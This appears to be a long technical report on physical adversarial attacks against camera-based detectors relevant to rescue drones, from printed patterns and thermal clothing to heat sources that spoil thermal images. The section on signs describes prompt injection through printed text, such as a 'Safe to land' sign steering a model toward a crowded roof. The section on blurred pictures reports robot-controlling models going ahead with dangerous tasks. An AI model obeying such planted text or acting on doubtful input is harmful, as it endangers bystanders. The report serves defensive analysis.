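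| Method and budget | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographs of attacked prints | Accuracy on photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Single step, 4/255 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Repeated steps, 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps, 4/255 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 63.7% |
| Least likely label, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
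| Least likely label, 4/255 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The method that was most effective on the digital files was the least effective after printing and photographing, which removed almost all of its effect at 4/255. Each row is based on about 100 pictures, so differences of a few points may be chance, but this reversal is much larger than that. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the refined methods depend on exact relationships between pixel values, which the camera destroys. Attacks that had fooled the model with high confidence as digital files survived even less often. With the least-likely-label method at 16/255, photographing undid 87.5% of them, compared with 72.2% for randomly chosen pictures.

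Still, the crude single-step method lost almost none of its effectiveness at a perturbation size of 16/255, even though the researchers had not adjusted it for the printer or the camera. They expected that an attack designed with the camera in mind would do better.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that an error in a few frames should not matter to a moving car, because it records a stop sign from many distances as it approaches. They printed 100 cropped pictures of stop signs, with and without perturbations, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, a detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. The share of attacks that no longer worked rose from 32% at the shorter distance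 to 86% at the longer one. They asked whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be little more than a curiosity.

The paper's evidence was weaker than its title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the signs even without an attack, so a perturbation could have little further effect. A second experiment also counts against the paper's conclusion, because the effect of the single-step method on a classifier grew with distance. The classifier recognised 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, but only 7% and 30% at 1.5 metres. These perturbations were coarser than the ones that distance had removed, and their budget was 51/255, more than three times the largest that Kurakin and colleagues had printed.

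In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues designed perturbations to work across many views at once. They 3D-printed a turtle coloured so that a classifier would label it a rifle, and a baseball coloured so that it would be labelled an espresso. They then photographed each object 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10.

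After this result, a changing viewpoint was no longer enough reason to dismiss physical attacks. But it did not fully answer the objection from Lu and colleagues, who had mainly attacked a detector, which has to locate objects in a wider scene, whereas Athalye and colleagues attacked a classifier whose internals they knew. Taking several photographs also helps the defender. If each photograph of the baseball had an independent 10% chance of being classified correctly, five photographs would give a 41% chance of at least one correct answer. Successive drone frames are far from independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

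### Designing for many views

Athalye and colleagues called their method expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for a change that misleads the model on one picture. This one looks for a change that misleads it on average over a range of simulated views. It chooses the altered picture or surface x′ that maximises

E[log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here t is one simulated view, with its own angle, distance, lighting and camera noise, and E is the average over the views the attacker expects. P(y′ | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives the wrong label y′ in that view. The function d measures how different the altered and original versions look, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises that difference. The search takes repeated gradient steps, as PGD does, but draws a new sample of views for each step.

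A pattern designed to work on average across many views has to be bolder than one designed for a single fixed view. Suppose that brightening one small printed square lowers the detector's score in 70% of views and raises it by the same amount in the other 30%. The average effect is then only 40% of the effect in a single fixed view, so the square needs 2.5 times the change to make up the difference. If the views split evenly, the average effect is zero. Fine detail is especially likely to cancel in this way because a shift of one pixel can swap its light and dark parts, while a broad light area looks much the same after the shift.

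Athalye and colleagues likewise report that a perturbation must be larger to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together than to survive rotation alone, and that solid objects generally need larger perturbations than flat pictures. In simulation, their flat pictures produced the intended label in 96.4% of views and their objects in 83.4%. By their measure of colour difference per pixel, the average perturbation was about 100 times larger for the objects.

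Attackers often add two penalties to this kind of search. Both became popular through Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, who printed patterned spectacle frames to mislead face recognition in 2016. The first penalty, the non-printability score, is

NPS = Σ Π |c − p|,

where c is a colour in the pattern and p is a colour that the printer can produce. For each c, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the results over the whole pattern. The product is zero if c matches any printable colour exactly. This works against faint changes because a printer offers only certain shades. If two neighbouring shades were ten steps apart, a change of four steps would either vanish or become a change of ten.

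The second penalty, total variation, discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) gives it as

TV = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²),

where rᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pattern in row i and column j. Take a square of 20 × 20 pixels. A checkerboard that alternates between four steps up and four steps down is nearly invisible, yet its total variation is about 4,600. A solid square 40 steps brighter than its surroundings has a total variation of about 3,200, because only its edges count. The penalty therefore favours a plainly visible block over a faint texture.

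*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists many later studies that adopted the smoothness penalty. *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* notes that the penalty slows the search and makes the attack less successful on digital files. Smooth, printable patterns also don't work on every model. The original spectacle frames failed against newer face recognition models, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024). In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that physical attacks generally use larger perturbations to withstand real conditions, which makes the perturbations visible to people.

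### How many pixels a print gets

Distance limits how much of any pattern a camera can record. For a camera pointing straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is the height multiplied by the width of the pixel on the sensor, divided by the focal length of the lens. With pixels of 2.4 micrometres, a lens of 8.8 millimetres and a height of 100 metres, that is

100 m × 0.0000024 m ÷ 0.0088 m ≈ 0.027 m,

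or about 2.7 centimetres.

At 100 metres, a large poster of 1.19 × 0.84 metres covers about 44 × 31 pixels. At 50 metres, the height of the drones on Monviso, it covers about 87 × 62, and in a satellite picture with 30 centimetres per pixel, about 4 × 3. A regular pattern needs at least two pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes, so at 100 metres the camera cannot properly record stripes that repeat more often than every 5.5 centimetres. Blur and compression increase this minimum spacing.

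The weighted sum from the first section gives a rough idea of how much this weakens an attack. There, changing all 150,528 colour values of a picture by 4/255 shifted the score by 2.36. The poster at 100 metres has only 44 × 31 × 3 = 4,092 values, so with the same average weight of 0.001, the same change shifts the score by 0.064. To shift it by 2.36, each value would have to change by 58% of the whole brightness range, about 147 steps, which anyone would notice. From the satellite, the poster has 36 values, and changing all of them from black to white would shift the score by only 0.036.

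A real detector probably gives more weight to pixels near a person than to distant grass, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. An attacker could also use a larger sheet, but to fill a picture of 224 × 224 pixels it would need to be about 6 metres wide for the drone and 67 metres wide for the satellite. Researchers who test patterns from the air therefore use visible patches.

### 144,000 printed ballot ovals

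The largest test of faint printed noise comes from election security. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who takes control of a ballot printer and adds noise to blank ovals so that a machine counts them as votes. They trained four models to test this and did not attack any system used in elections. The models were a weighted sum of 2,000 pixel values, much like the formula in the first section; two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20; and CaiT, a transformer with about 57 million parameters.

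Of the six attacks, one capped the change to each pixel, as ε does. Another capped the sum of all the changes, and a third capped the square root of the sum of their squares. The other three capped the number of altered pixels. The researchers ran each attack at six budgets on 1,000 ovals for each model, for a total of 144,000 prints. Six election security experts looked at printed samples and picked noise levels they considered undetectable, and the main comparison uses their most common choice for each attack.

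Half of the ovals were blank and half were filled, so an accuracy of 50% usually means that the attack made the model misread every blank oval, while it still read the filled ones correctly. The table gives accuracy on screen first and on paper second.

| Model | Unaltered prints | Cap on each pixel | Cap on the sum of changes | Cap on the root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.7% | 50.0%, then 58.3% | 50.0%, then 60.3% | 50.0%, then 55.2% |
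| VGG-16 | 97.2% | 0%, then 100% | 50.0%, then 70.8% | 0%, then 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6% | 0%, then 100% | 0%, then 97.1% | 0%, then 98.9% |
| CaiT | 99.4% | 50.0%, then 54.0% | 49.9%, then 50.1% | 49.8%, then 50.3% |

The attack that limited the root of the summed squares of the pixel changes was the strongest, or tied for strongest, against every model on digital images, but after printing, the attack that limited the sum of the changes did the most damage to three of the four models. Attacks that altered only a few pixels had little effect after printing, with accuracy staying between 91.9% and 100%. Testing only digital files would therefore have identified the wrong attack as the main threat, as it would have in the experiments of Kurakin and colleagues.

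A likely reason is that a cap on the total change lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels. The total budget used could turn 20 of the 2,000 pixels from white to black. The per-pixel budget of 16/255 permits about six times as much change in total, but only if the attacker spreads it thinly over the whole picture. Kamal and colleagues looked for an explanation in how faithfully the printer reproduced each kind of noise but did not find one. Single-pixel noise was among the least effective, even though the printer copied it best by two of their three measures.

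At a per-pixel budget of 8/255, a common laboratory standard for invisible noise, accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 50.1% on screen but was at least 97.0% for all four models after the images were printed and re-photographed. Some attacked batches scored higher than the unaltered prints, such as 100% against 97.2% for VGG-16, so differences of two or three points are probably weak evidence of the attack's effect. The attack may well have had no effect on ResNet-20, which scored 97.1% in print.

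CaiT is the main exception, but its noise was more visible than the comparison suggests. The comparison used a per-pixel budget of 16/255 and a sum of 20, while none of the six experts chose budgets above 8/255 and 4 for that model. At the experts' upper limits, CaiT's accuracy on printed images was 97.0% with the per-pixel cap and 74.6% with the cap on the sum. If all the errors fell on blank ovals, the second figure still means that about half of those ovals were misread. Faint printed noise can therefore work on some models at close range, and model size gave no protection.

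Scanning a sheet of paper preserves such noise much better than photographing a hillside. In the earlier study by Mahmood and colleagues, which used ovals of the same pixel size, each scanner pixel covered 0.127 millimetres of paper. At 100 metres, each drone camera pixel covers about 215 times that width. A document scanner also holds the page at a fixed distance under its own lamp. Kamal and colleagues printed a black bar on each page to help the scanner set its contrast, and software lined up the scan with the original layout. Drone photographs are subject to haze, movement, shadows and a target at an unknown angle, and the camera often compresses them heavily.

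Other conditions in the ballot test made the attacks less likely to succeed. Black-and-white laser printers reproduce pale greys poorly, and a photographic printer might keep more of the pattern. The researchers also cleaned the scans with a noise-removal program before classifying them, and none of the six attacks averaged over simulated prints and scans. An attack designed for printing, scanning and noise removal together might do better, although the averaging would probably make its noise more visible.

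The two kinds of attacker also need different success rates. Errors on a small share of ballots can decide a close election. By a formula that Kamal and colleagues derived, if the leading candidate has 48% of the vote and is one point ahead, altering about 1.9% of ballots would on average erase the lead, provided that the machine misreads every altered blank oval and officials discard ballots with two marks. An attacker hiding a person from a search drone, however, needs the pattern to work in nearly every frame that shows the person.

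### Visible patches also lose strength

Even clearly visible patterns can lose most of their effect when printed. Biton and colleagues put visible patches on a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and measured the confidence of two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, in identifying each object from half a metre away. The average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 when the patch was added to the image file, and 0.90 when the same patch was printed and stuck on the object.

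Confidence matters to a user only when it crosses the detector's threshold for reporting an object. At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors would have missed two of the ten cases with digital patches and none with printed ones. YOLOv3 was more confident about the potted plant with the printed patch (0.87) than with no patch (0.81).

The comparison by Biton and colleagues shows that a patch's effect in a digital image is a poor estimate of its effect on a physical object, even at arm's length and with an expensive printer. They also conclude that attackers must develop patterns in the physical world to be sure of success, but the comparison doesn't establish this. It covers two existing attacks with a software library's default settings, and the 3D-printed turtle shows that a pattern designed on a computer can survive.

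As an alternative to printing a patch, researchers projected a pattern onto the object, photographed the result and adjusted the pattern repeatedly, so that the search accounted for colour errors and camera noise. In one example, a patch lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence in a cup from 1.0 to 0.4 in the digital image but had no effect when printed as a sticker. When the researchers developed the patch by projection, the detector missed the cup entirely. The method needs a stationary object and a clear line of sight for both the projector and the camera. It works better on light surfaces and with a stronger projector, and its patterns changed the recorded picture more than the printed patches did.

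## Field experiments with patterns, clothing and signs

Biton and colleagues tested their printed patches from half a metre away. A search drone films from 50 metres or more, so a pattern on the ground has to work at long range. It also has to work in changing light and on a target that may move. Researchers in such trials mostly use visible objects and hope that people nearby will take them for something ordinary.

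### Printed sheets on cars, seen from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran one of the first such trials from the air. They used a white-box attack to try to stop a version of YOLOv3, which they had trained themselves, from detecting cars. They designed each pattern using hundreds of photographs of the place where they would use it. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They put a printed sheet on the car's roof or, in the street only, laid printed strips on the ground around it.

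The trial used three cars and covered eleven combinations of car, placement, light and movement. It produced 5,783 frames with patterns and 1,568 without. At 25 frames a second, the footage with patterns lasts less than four minutes, so the frames are repeated views of a few arrangements, not thousands of separate trials.

Du and colleagues measured how much each pattern lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present. They also pasted random patterns into the digital images for comparison.

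| Scene and placement | Random pattern, on screen | Optimised pattern, on screen | Optimised pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The outdoor column uses a slightly different average, so only large differences between the columns are meaningful. In the street, the strips around the car performed best in the digital tests but worst outdoors. The roof sheets worked better in the car park in the digital tests, but when the researchers filmed the grey and white cars in both places, the cars were much better hidden in the street. The greater height may explain this, though the camera and the patterns also differed.

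A 25% fall in a car's score may not hide it from the detector, because a car that scored 0.9 without a pattern would still average about 0.67, well above the reporting threshold of 0.5. The strongest result in the car park came from a blue car in the shade that had started with a lower score than the others.

The trial also didn't test a random pattern outdoors. In the on-screen car park tests, a random pattern on the roof halved the detector's confidence, a larger drop than the optimised sheet achieved on two of the three real cars. Some of the outdoor effect may come simply from covering the roof.

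*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about placement but doesn't add a second field trial. Its outdoor scores and frame totals exactly match those of Du and colleagues, and its table of outdoor results cites their paper. The digital tests are new, and their measures include mean average precision, which was also used in the smoke-detector tests and is closer to what a user would notice.

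By that measure, the detector scored 56.2 out of 100 on unaltered pictures of the street, 6.0 with the optimised sheet on the roof, and 7.5 with strips around the car. The roof was therefore at least as effective a placement on screen as well, and the reversal that Woo and Lee emphasise depends on measuring confidence instead of detections. Their finding that simulating rain, fog and snow during the design of a pattern makes it weaker also depends on this choice. Confidence fell less with those patterns, but precision fell further in every placement. A random pattern on the roof, with no optimisation, reduced precision to 20.0.

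The trial is evidence that a large printed sheet can sometimes hide a car from 40 to 60 metres, if the attacker knows both the detector and the place. It did not test hiding a person. The roof sheet was the same size as the poster in the previous section, which covered about 1,360 pixels from 100 metres, while the head and shoulders of a standing person, seen from directly above, cover about 200 pixels. Du and colleagues also note that patterns built to hide people from an earlier detector, YOLOv2, transferred poorly to YOLOv3, partly because YOLOv3 finds small objects better.

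Anyone beside the car could easily see the sheets. From the air, an operator would see a small coloured rectangle on the roof, which could pass for luggage or a tarpaulin.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Some consumer drones can follow a chosen person at a steady distance. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a patterned umbrella to make these drones come too close.

The drone's tracking software draws a box around the person in each frame. It has no direct measurement of distance, so it uses the size of the box. If the box shrinks, the drone assumes that the person has moved away and flies forward until the box returns to its original size. A pattern that makes the software draw the box too small therefore pulls the drone in. If the box is a fraction k of its proper height and the drone began at a distance Z₀, it settles at

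Z = k × Z₀.

A drone that starts 10 metres away and detects a box half the proper height will stop at 5 metres. To bring it closer, the pattern has to shrink the box further as the drone approaches, which Xie and colleagues designed theirs to do.

The researchers first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, with tracking models they knew in full, and report that every attempt pulled it close enough to be caught, hit or exposed to short-range interference. They then tested three commercial drones as black boxes: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1. The attack affected all three, and the researchers demonstrated captures and crashes. The 100% success rate applies to the drone they built, where they had the most knowledge and control.

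The commercial tests make this some of the strongest field evidence of attacks on finished products. Unlike the patterns on the cars, these did not depend on photographs of the place of attack. However, the researchers mainly considered drones within 20 metres of the person, a typical distance for following somebody but much closer than a search drone flies.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people about how noticeable their patterns were. An umbrella is easy to explain on a city street but much harder to explain on a dry hillside, where the person holding it has to tilt it towards the drone.

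This attack would not work on most search flights, because a drone that photographs a mountainside along a planned route isn't following anyone and so has no tracking box to shrink. The person under the umbrella must also be the one the drone is following, and a lost hiker who wants to be found would have no reason to use the attack. It could matter when a drone follows a member of a ground team, or when police use a drone to search for somebody who is hiding.

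### Clothing that hides people from thermal cameras

A printed colour pattern affects a thermal camera only if the ink or material changes how much heat escapes. To mislead a thermal detector, clothing needs some areas that look warm and others that look cold. Zhu and colleagues made such clothing and tested it on people from several angles in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, a 2022 computer-vision conference paper.

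The clothing experiment, unlike the car trial, compared the optimised pattern with patterns that had not been optimised. In physical tests, the optimised clothing reduced the average precision of a thermal version of YOLOv3 by nearly two thirds. A random pattern of warm and cold areas reduced it by a little over a quarter, and clothing that blocked heat evenly by a little under a quarter. Most of the effect therefore came from the optimised arrangement. Like the printed patches, the clothing was less effective outdoors than in simulation, where the reduction was close to nine tenths.

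These tests did not reproduce a drone search. Thermal cameras usually have far fewer pixels than colour cameras. With 12-micrometre pixels and a 13.5-millimetre lens, each pixel covers about 9 centimetres of ground from a height of 100 metres, so a person's back is about six pixels wide. At most three pairs of warm and cold stripes can fit in that width, or about six pairs from 50 metres. A pattern with finer detail will blur into a uniform, lukewarm patch, and the comparison suggests that uniform insulation is much less effective against a detector.

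The Norwegian Red Cross volunteers described in the first section also look at thermal pictures themselves, and clothing that confuses detection software may still show them an obviously human shape with odd markings. From close by, the wearer might only look bulky.

Rescuers already face a simpler version of this hazard in the foil survival blanket, which a hiker may well carry. The blanket holds in body heat and reflects the cold sky, so it can make a casualty much harder to see in a thermal image. The effect requires no knowledge of the detector, and it can hide the person from volunteers as well as software.

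### Signs that a model reads as instructions

Vision-language models can read words in a scene, but they don't reliably distinguish those words from their operator's instructions. An attacker can therefore write a message where the camera will see it, and the model may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes CHAI, an attack that uses printed signs. In one test, a model had to choose between two roofs for a drone's emergency landing, one empty and one crowded. The researchers placed a sign on the crowded roof with words such as "Safe to land", and the model chose that roof in 68.1% of cases. The attack succeeded in 92% of cases in another version, where a flight simulator ran the drone in real time and the model's decisions affected the images it received next.

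Simple signs often had no effect. The researchers used one program to search for effective wording and then adjusted the colour, size and position of the text. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's task and can query it repeatedly but doesn't know its weights. This is realistic when a rescue team uses a commercial model that anyone can rent, but generous to the attacker when the team's system is private.

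Both drone tests took place in simulation. *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's account of the project, reports that the tests with printed signs used a small robotic car indoors. The project has not yet shown that a sign on a roof can bring down a real drone despite glare, vibration and a changing angle. However, large letters should survive distance better than a fine pattern, because sign-writers choose them to be readable from far away.

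In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of printed text on a physical robot arm that sorted objects. They wrote 20 messages of four kinds: ordinary-looking signs, new definitions of the task, notes supposedly from someone in authority, and direct contradictions of the operator's command. They combined these with three scene arrangements and three wordings of the command. According to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), the study comprised 5,670 trials on three models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Some models were more susceptible than others, and some of the false-authority and contradiction messages succeeded at high rates.

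Covering all text in the image before the model processed it stopped every attack. A sorting robot can probably do without signs, but a rescue robot may need them. People trapped by floods paint "HELP" on roofs, tankers carry hazard labels, and search teams mark buildings they have checked. A robot that ignores all writing would lose this information, while one that acts on it has to judge which signs are genuine. False signs also attract less suspicion in a disaster, because improvised writing is common and crews expect messages on roofs.

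The danger is limited to systems that use a vision-language model to choose actions. The software used on Monviso and the smoke detectors cannot follow written instructions. A team that adds a language model to plan routes, pick landing sites or summarise video for the operator introduces this weakness.

### A robot that acts on a blurred picture

In November 2026 Robocurve, an American company that evaluates robot safety, published a study called RoboSpoof. Antipov (2026) explains in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* that the researchers altered the camera pictures before the model received them. The study is sometimes reported alongside the printed signs, but it was a digital attack on a physical robot, and nobody placed anything misleading in the scene.

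Five current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, took turns controlling two robot arms using three cameras. The researchers asked each model to do five dangerous things that it should have refused, such as stabbing an object that was actually a baby doll or pouring water into a toaster. They ran each task 12 times per model with clear pictures, blurred pictures, and pictures that hid the danger, in which the doll appeared as an apple and a bottle of bleach had a soft drink label.

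| Pictures | Attempts at the dangerous task |
|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 of 300 (97%) |

The last row is the least surprising. When the picture falsely shows an apple, a model has no reason to refuse to cut it, however cautious it is. The results for blurred pictures are more informative, because the blur was a good reason to doubt the input. Gemini 4 Argon still went ahead in 45% of those trials, and the other four models did so in 97% to 100%.

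The detectors in *AegisBench* stopped reporting detections when their view was obscured, but these models kept operating. That is arguably worse for a robot that moves rubble, because even without an attacker, dust on the lens could lead it to lift or cut something without knowing what lies underneath.

ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) points out that the researchers gave the dangerous orders and that no model began a harmful task on its own. Antipov adds that another AI model judged whether each trial counted as an attempt, and that nobody checked where the objects ended up. The containers were empty and the socket had no power. The percentages therefore measure decisions to go ahead, not injuries, and they come from only five tasks, none involving rescue.

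### Stripes and the judgement of distance

Robots and drones often use two side-by-side cameras to estimate how far away an obstacle is. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reported that black-and-white stripes can disrupt these estimates, in both AI models and older algorithms, and might cause a vehicle to swerve or collide.

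A near object appears in noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in nearly the same position. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object that shifts by d pixels between the pictures is at a distance

Z = f × B ÷ d.

With f = 1,000 and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a wall 5 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two pictures. To measure that shift, the software has to find the same point of the wall in both, but on a repeating pattern several points look the same. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15, 20 and 25 pixels all fit equally well, and the wall could be 6.7, 5 or 4 metres away.

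The ambiguity comes from repeating patterns in the scene, so an attacker may need to know little about the software, and few bystanders would find a striped surface suspicious. It can also arise without an attacker, because fences, shutters, railings and corrugated roofs all repeat, and a drone flying low over a damaged town will meet plenty of them. The finding should apply to any rescue drone or ground robot that relies on two cameras alone to avoid obstacles. One that also measures distance by laser or radar can compare the cameras' estimate with another reading. The finding does not apply to detecting people in photographs.

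### What happens with commercial systems

Most of the trials above used research models, or products the researchers had picked to suit the attack. Traffic-sign recognition allows a broader comparison, because academics have published many attacks on it and ordinary cars now include it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., NDSS 2025) tested published attacks on commercial systems.

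Some attacks worked every time against one function of a particular system but did not generalise to the others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested. Wang and colleagues think memory is a major reason. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it commonly keeps it in memory until the car has passed the sign's location. An attacker must therefore prevent recognition during the whole approach to hide a sign, but may need only a brief success to plant a false one.

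A search tool could use memory in the same way, by keeping a mark on the map after a single confident sighting. This would make it harder to hide somebody from the tool but easier to fill the map with false marks, each of which might take up hours of a ground team's time.

The results on cars and drones are compatible because the two systems use camera frames differently. A follow-me drone steers by the current size of the box around a person, so a small, steady error in each frame keeps moving it. Having detected the person in earlier frames doesn't correct the distance. A sign reader needs only a few good frames out of many. Whether a published attack works on a product therefore depends heavily on how the product uses each frame, and few researchers have bought and tested the tools that rescue teams use.

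### Why looking again may not help

The case that Lu and colleagues made for moving cameras is strongest if every frame gives the detector a fresh chance, as in the earlier calculation for the baseball. If the detector misses the person with probability m in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in n frames is

1 − mⁿ.

Even if a pattern makes a detector miss a person in 90% of frames, the detector still has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding them at least once in ten independent frames.

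At 25 frames a second, ten frames of video from a real flight span less than half a second. The light, the angle and the pattern hardly change in that time, so whatever made the detector fail in the first frame is still there in the tenth. The car trial gives some evidence of this. In the car park, the average effect over roughly a thousand frames was three times as large on the blue car as on the white one. If chance variation between frames had decided the outcome, the two averages would have been nearly equal.

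Suppose a pattern hides a person from the detector in every frame on four passes out of five, but in only half the frames on the fifth because of the sun or the viewing angle. The average miss rate is 90%, but the detector is much less likely to find the person in ten frames from one pass than if each frame had an independent 90% chance of a miss.

| How the misses occur | Chance that ten frames find the person |
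|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 65% |
| Always on four passes in five, in half the frames on the fifth | 20% |
| Always on nine passes in ten, never on the tenth | 10% |

In the second case, filming for longer hardly helps. Even with a thousand frames from one pass, the detector finds the person only 20% of the time, because in four passes out of five it misses them in every frame. A second pass under unrelated conditions would raise the figure to 36%.

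Photographic searches usually capture each spot fewer times than video does. The Monviso team took about 2,600 pictures of 183 hectares, or one for every 700 square metres. If they had used a 20-megapixel camera with the lens from the earlier example, each picture would have covered about 75 × 50 metres from that height, and each spot would have appeared in about five pictures. On a planned flight, those five would come from nearly the same height and within a short time of each other.

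A second look therefore helps only if it changes something the pattern depends on. The drone can fly from another side, at another height or at another time of day. A thermal camera works even better against a printed pattern because the print may not appear in its images, though a thick cover would block both thermal and ordinary cameras. Running a different detector on the same images helps only to the extent that the attack doesn't transfer to it.

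All of this takes flying time. In the clear conditions simulated in *AegisBench*, the detectors found at least three quarters of the people on the first look, so a second pass over the same ground could find at most the remaining quarter. If the missing person is equally likely to be anywhere, a first pass over new ground is at least three times as likely to find them. A team would need a particular reason to suspect interference before flying the same slope again.

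## Experiments that interfere with the sensor itself

A second pass with a thermal camera is a good defense against a printed pattern, but thermal cameras have their own weaknesses. Every sensor relies on assumptions about the scene, such as that nothing in view is far hotter than everything else. Interference that breaks such an assumption can spoil the image without changing the person or obstacle in front of the sensor. People nearby may not notice, because they can't see infrared light, feel a small heat source only from close by, and have no reason to suspect an ordinary object such as a mirror.

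### Three weaknesses of thermal cameras

In *The Heat is On* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues studied the Boson, the T2S and the XK-C130, three commercial thermal cameras of the kinds that drones and self-driving vehicles use. They found that a heat source in view can disrupt the camera at three points: when it converts heat readings to shades of grey, when it calibrates itself, and in the lens. The attacker needs no access to the camera or the detection software, though knowing how that camera model works helps.

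A thermal sensor records thousands of heat levels, but the finished picture usually has only 256 shades of grey. Equalisation decides which levels share a shade. A common method limits how many pixels any one heat level may count for and spreads the excess over the other levels, so that a large, uniform background doesn't use up most of the shades. If no level reaches the limit, the camera in effect stretches the readings evenly between the coldest and hottest points:

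g = α × 255 × (h − hₘᵢₙ) ÷ (hₘₐₓ − hₘᵢₙ).

Here h is a pixel's heat reading, g is its shade of grey, hₘᵢₙ and hₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest readings in the picture, and α is a constant for the camera.

Suppose the coldest point reads 6,500, most of the ground 7,000 and a person 7,500. If α is 1, the person gets shade 255 and the ground 128. A hot object reading 16,500 then enters the frame. The person's shade drops to 26 and the ground's to 13, so the contrast between them shrinks from 127 steps to 13, although neither has changed temperature.

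Because hₘₐₓ applies to the whole picture, the hot object can be anywhere in view. Bhupathiraju and colleagues confirmed that a person in the image lost the same share of brightness wherever the person stood. The hot object therefore needs a line of sight to the camera but almost no aiming. The effect weakens with distance. The person's brightness fell by 91% when the hot object was 2 metres from the camera and by 50% at 20 metres.

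Cameras are vulnerable in this way only when they stretch the readings evenly, which depends on the scene. At one typical setting of the limit, this would happen in 19%, 35% and 61% of the images in three public collections of thermal images from cars and drones. Two other equalisation methods didn't avoid the problem. When a heat source was simulated, detectors missed 66% to 87% of the pedestrians in images processed with those methods.

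Calibration corrects for drift, which makes some pixels read too high or too low. Many cameras estimate each pixel's error from recent frames and subtract it from later pictures until the next calibration, usually two to five minutes later. In the T2S, the estimate E moves about a fifth of the way towards each new reading R:

Eₜ = 0.2 × Rₜ + 0.8 × Eₜ₋₁.

After ten updates with a hot object in view, the estimate has moved 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of the way towards the object's reading. The camera has treated the object as an error and keeps subtracting it after it is gone, which leaves a dark ghost of the same shape. If the object had a human outline, a detector may report a pedestrian on an empty road minutes later.

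The lens can also produce a ghost when some of the heat reflects between its surfaces and forms a fainter image on the opposite side of the picture. If the optical centre is at (x₀, y₀) and the source at (xₛ, yₛ), the ghost appears at (2x₀ − xₛ, 2y₀ − yₛ). In a picture of 640 × 512 pixels with the optical centre in the middle, a source at (100, 400) produces a ghost at (540, 112). In ordinary cameras, such reflections appear as polygons because the aperture is a polygon. Thermal cameras usually have round apertures and lens materials that scatter little infrared, so the ghost keeps the shape of the source.

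### What the detectors lost

Bhupathiraju and colleagues first added the measured effects to recorded driving images. Before the attack on equalisation, mean average precision for pedestrians (on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, 0.35 for YOLOv5 and 0.30 for YOLOv8. A strong heat source brought all three below 0.1. The abstract gives the loss as 50%, but by these figures each detector lost at least two thirds of its score.

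They also tested two models that combine thermal and visible-light images, leaving the visible-light images unaltered. Before the interference, both models scored at least 0.94 for pedestrians. The score fell by 0.80 for a version of Faster R-CNN that joins the two images at the input, and by 0.31 for DAMSDet, which analyses them separately and then selects features from each. The abstract's figure of 45% matches neither result and obscures the difference between them. However, DAMSDet was no better at rejecting false people. Lens ghosts fooled it in up to 98% of images, compared with 91% for Faster R-CNN.

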